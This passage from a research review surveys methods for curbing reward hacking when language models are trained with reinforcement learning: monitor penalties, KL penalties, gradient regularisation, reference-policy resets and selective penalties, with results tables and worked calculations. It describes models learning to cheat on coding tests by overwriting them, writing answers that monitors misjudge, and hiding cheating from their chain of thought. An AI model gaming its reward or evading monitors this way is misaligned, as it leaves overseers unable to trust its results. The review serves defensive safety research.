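In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) repeated the coding experiment with ten random seeds. All the runs included a KL penalty, but without a monitor all ten learned to cheat on the standard problems. They didn't compare different values of β, so this shows only that the penalty they used was not enough to prevent cheating.

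Monitors also did worse than the first benchmark suggested. In most runs with a simple probe or judge, the model learned to cheat, partly by writing answers that the monitor misjudged. Simulated monitors of similar accuracy but with random errors worked as well or better, because a model can't learn a pattern in random mistakes. A monitor's accuracy before training therefore poorly predicts how much protection it will give. The probe in the first benchmark was trained on examples of this loophole, whereas the new one was trained on other tasks. When the researchers again trained a probe on examples of the loophole, it suppressed cheating.

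Easier problems reduced cheating even without a monitor. All unmonitored runs learned to cheat when the model could initially solve 20 percent of the problems, but only 60 percent did when it could initially solve about half. GRPO's advantage calculation may explain this. If a cheat is the only success among 16 answers, its advantage is 3.9. If half the answers succeed, its advantage is 1, and any honest solutions among them get the same advantage. The UK AISI models had almost no honest successes that could be reinforced alongside their cheats.

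Stronger monitor penalties suppressed more cheating, but with a double-weight penalty that rose with the monitor's score, the model gave only wrong answers by the end of 40 percent of runs. Combining better judges, lower flagging thresholds and easier problems worked well in two other tasks. In one, it reduced agreement with patients' mistaken diagnoses to the level of a model trained without an incentive to agree. In the other, a judge almost eliminated invented facts in short biographies, while a probe reduced them by only 9 percentage points.

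Two other studies support using a monitor's output in training. *hacktrace* (2026) subtracted a monitor's score from the reward of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model wrote honest programs that also passed hidden tests in 16 to 17 percent of its attempts, compared with 3 to 6 percent with ordinary GRPO. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses a signal for the shortcut to change each answer's advantage instead of subtracting a fixed amount from its reward. This greatly reduced cheating in a task where unguarded training had led one model to cheat 99.9 percent of the time.

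Monitors can reduce cheating without losing right answers because they add information that the verifier and the reference policy lack. Moya and colleagues proved that verifier feedback alone can't guarantee this result. They also show that audits can remove this limit by revealing whether accepted answers are really correct. A correction based on audit labels can make cheats rarer and right answers more common, provided that it outweighs the verifier's pressure towards cheating.

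### Why a flat optimum might be safer

Gradient regularisation needs no monitor. Ackermann and colleagues start from the idea that many exploits are sharp peaks in the proxy reward. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer a high score if it contains a few odd brackets and a low score if it doesn't. If the true reward changes only slightly between similar answers, a large jump in the proxy must be an error.

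They prove a lower bound on how inaccurate such a proxy is. Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers never differ by more than m, but with probability P the policy writes a similar pair whose proxy rewards differ by more than K, where K is greater than m. Then

excess loss ≥ 2·[σ(K) − σ(m)]²·P

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. The loss measures how badly the proxy predicts preferences. With m = 0.2, K = 2 and P = 10 percent, the excess is at least 0.022. For comparison, guessing at random gives a total loss of 0.69.

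The rest of the argument is that a policy at a flat optimum produces few such pairs, because if small changes to the network's parameters barely reduce the reward, small changes to the policy's answers shouldn't either. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, so it doesn't strictly apply to text.

To steer training towards flat optima, the method subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward gradient from the objective. Computing the effect of this term exactly would be expensive, so the researchers approximate it with a trial step. If g is the ordinary gradient, ε is a small number and g′ is the gradient after moving the parameters by εg, the policy moves in the direction

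g − γ·(g′ − g)/ε

where γ sets the strength. When the slope gets steeper ahead, g′ is larger than g and the update shrinks. A policy at the foot of a narrow peak therefore climbs it more slowly, or turns away if γ is large enough, while a gentle slope has little effect. The calculation reuses the same sampled answers. In one experiment, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

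### Results against a KL penalty

Ackermann and colleagues compared the guards on general instructions and school mathematics problems. For the general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano chose between each answer and a reference answer. For the mathematics, the reward came from either an exact rule or a small language model used as a judge. All the other models were from the Qwen 2.5 family.

| Training | Instructions, 3B model (win rate) | Maths, exact rule, 0.5B (accuracy) | Maths, judge, 0.5B (accuracy) | Maths, judge, 1.5B (accuracy) |
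|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No guard | 44.2% | 52.1% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 44.2% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation did best in every column. The KL penalty helped a lot when the larger model trained against a judge, but did harm when the smaller one trained against an exact rule. This partly supports the case for dropping the penalty when answers are easy to check. The researchers tuned neither guard's strength for the mathematics tasks, so a better choice of β might narrow the gap. On the instructions, where they tuned both, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty by about 2 to 3 points in each of three repeats with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

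The method can fail when an exploit is flat. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it might even steer a policy towards such an exploit, though they saw no case of this. The LeetCode loophole could be a flat exploit, because once a program has replaced the tests, almost any change to the rest of it still earns full reward, so there is no sharp peak to avoid. Ackermann and colleagues didn't test a loophole of that kind.

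### Why resetting the reference policy helped

A reference reset replaces the reference policy with the current one at intervals during training. *Scaling Up RL* uses resets because the KL term can dominate the objective late in training, when the policy has moved far from the original reference and further updates become small.

Resets also weaken the penalty. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the policy after k rounds is

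π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(k·r(y)/β)

which is the optimum for a single run with a penalty of β/k. In the earlier two-behaviour example, a fixed penalty with β = 1 kept the exploit at 0.3 percent. With resets, the exploit would reach 52 percent after seven rounds. We might therefore expect resets to increase reward hacking.

Ackermann and colleagues found the opposite when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2 to 78.1 percent. They also improved two of the other three models, by 8 and 16 points, but hardly changed the fourth. Using a lower β from the start didn't achieve the same result, and lowering it in stages helped only partly, even though the theoretical optimum was the same.

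They argue that the path through training matters. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradient grew. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and so did the reward model's errors on the policy's answers. The next round then began in a region where the reward model was more accurate. Training has to continue for some time after the reward stops rising for this to work, so frequent resets would lose much of the benefit. The results come from learned reward models, and they don't show that resets are safe when a verifier has a universal loophole.

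### Penalising only the doubtful answers

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, keep the KL penalty but apply it to only about 10 percent of samples. They trained image generators, for which a typical proxy reward measures how accurately an image displays the requested words. A model can raise that score by putting legible text on an ugly, blurred background.

The method ranks each batch of images by the proxy and by two other reward models. If the proxy ranks an image much higher than the others do, the method treats its score as suspect and applies the KL penalty. The method also resets the reference policy and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group. The table shows results for two proxies, along with HPSv3, a measure of image quality not used in training.

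| Training | Text accuracy (proxy) | Image quality | Score for following object prompts (proxy) | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Selective penalty with resets | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The selective method matched the proxy scores of unpenalised training and avoided most of the loss in quality. On the object prompts, quality still fell below the starting model's, while the ordinary penalty improved quality. By this measure, the selective method reduced reward hacking on that task but did not eliminate it.

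The selective method also left more room for new abilities. After training on images of one to nine objects, it produced exactly ten on request 38 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for unpenalised training and 9 percent for an ordinary penalty with β = 0.04. The starting model did so only 1 percent of the time, so a penalty on every image discouraged a skill that the reference policy almost lacked.

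Vassoyan and colleagues also relaxed the penalty selectively, but where the reference policy was uncertain. The method from He and colleagues relaxes it where the reward seems reliable, which is better suited to preventing reward hacking. Their method needs other scorers that don't share the proxy's weaknesses. A second test suite or a monitor might work, but nobody has tested that with coding agents.

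### Combining a monitor with a drift penalty

Gradient regularisation is the only one of these guards that its designers tested mainly as a replacement for the KL penalty, though its formula would allow using both. Resets and selective penalties modify a KL penalty, so they require one. Monitors, easier problems and inoculation prompts change the reward or the data, so a developer can combine them with a KL penalty or with the χ² and occupancy penalties.

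A monitor and a KL penalty could prevent more cheating together than either does alone. On a LeetCode problem that the model can't solve, and with no monitor, a cheat earns 3 points more than an honest failure. If the original chance of cheating is 0.09 percent and β = 0.2, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of cheating by exp(15), about 3.3 million, and cheats almost every time. With a 90 percent accurate monitor and a 3-point penalty, a cheat averages 0.8 points and an honest failure 0.2, counting false alarms. Cheating still earns 0.6 points more, so the monitor alone wouldn't make honesty the better choice on that problem. With the KL penalty as well, that advantage multiplies the odds by only exp(3), about 20, and the optimal policy cheats less than 2 percent of the time.

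GRPO would undo part of this benefit when it rescales the rewards. A KL penalty could also weaken a monitor that reads the chain of thought, because it made UK AISI's models less likely to mention their cheating in their reasoning. Wong and colleagues avoided this problem because their models wrote no reasoning, and their monitors examined the answers or the model's activations. A developer who wants both guards on a reasoning model could apply the KL penalty only to the final answer, which helped somewhat in UK AISI's test.
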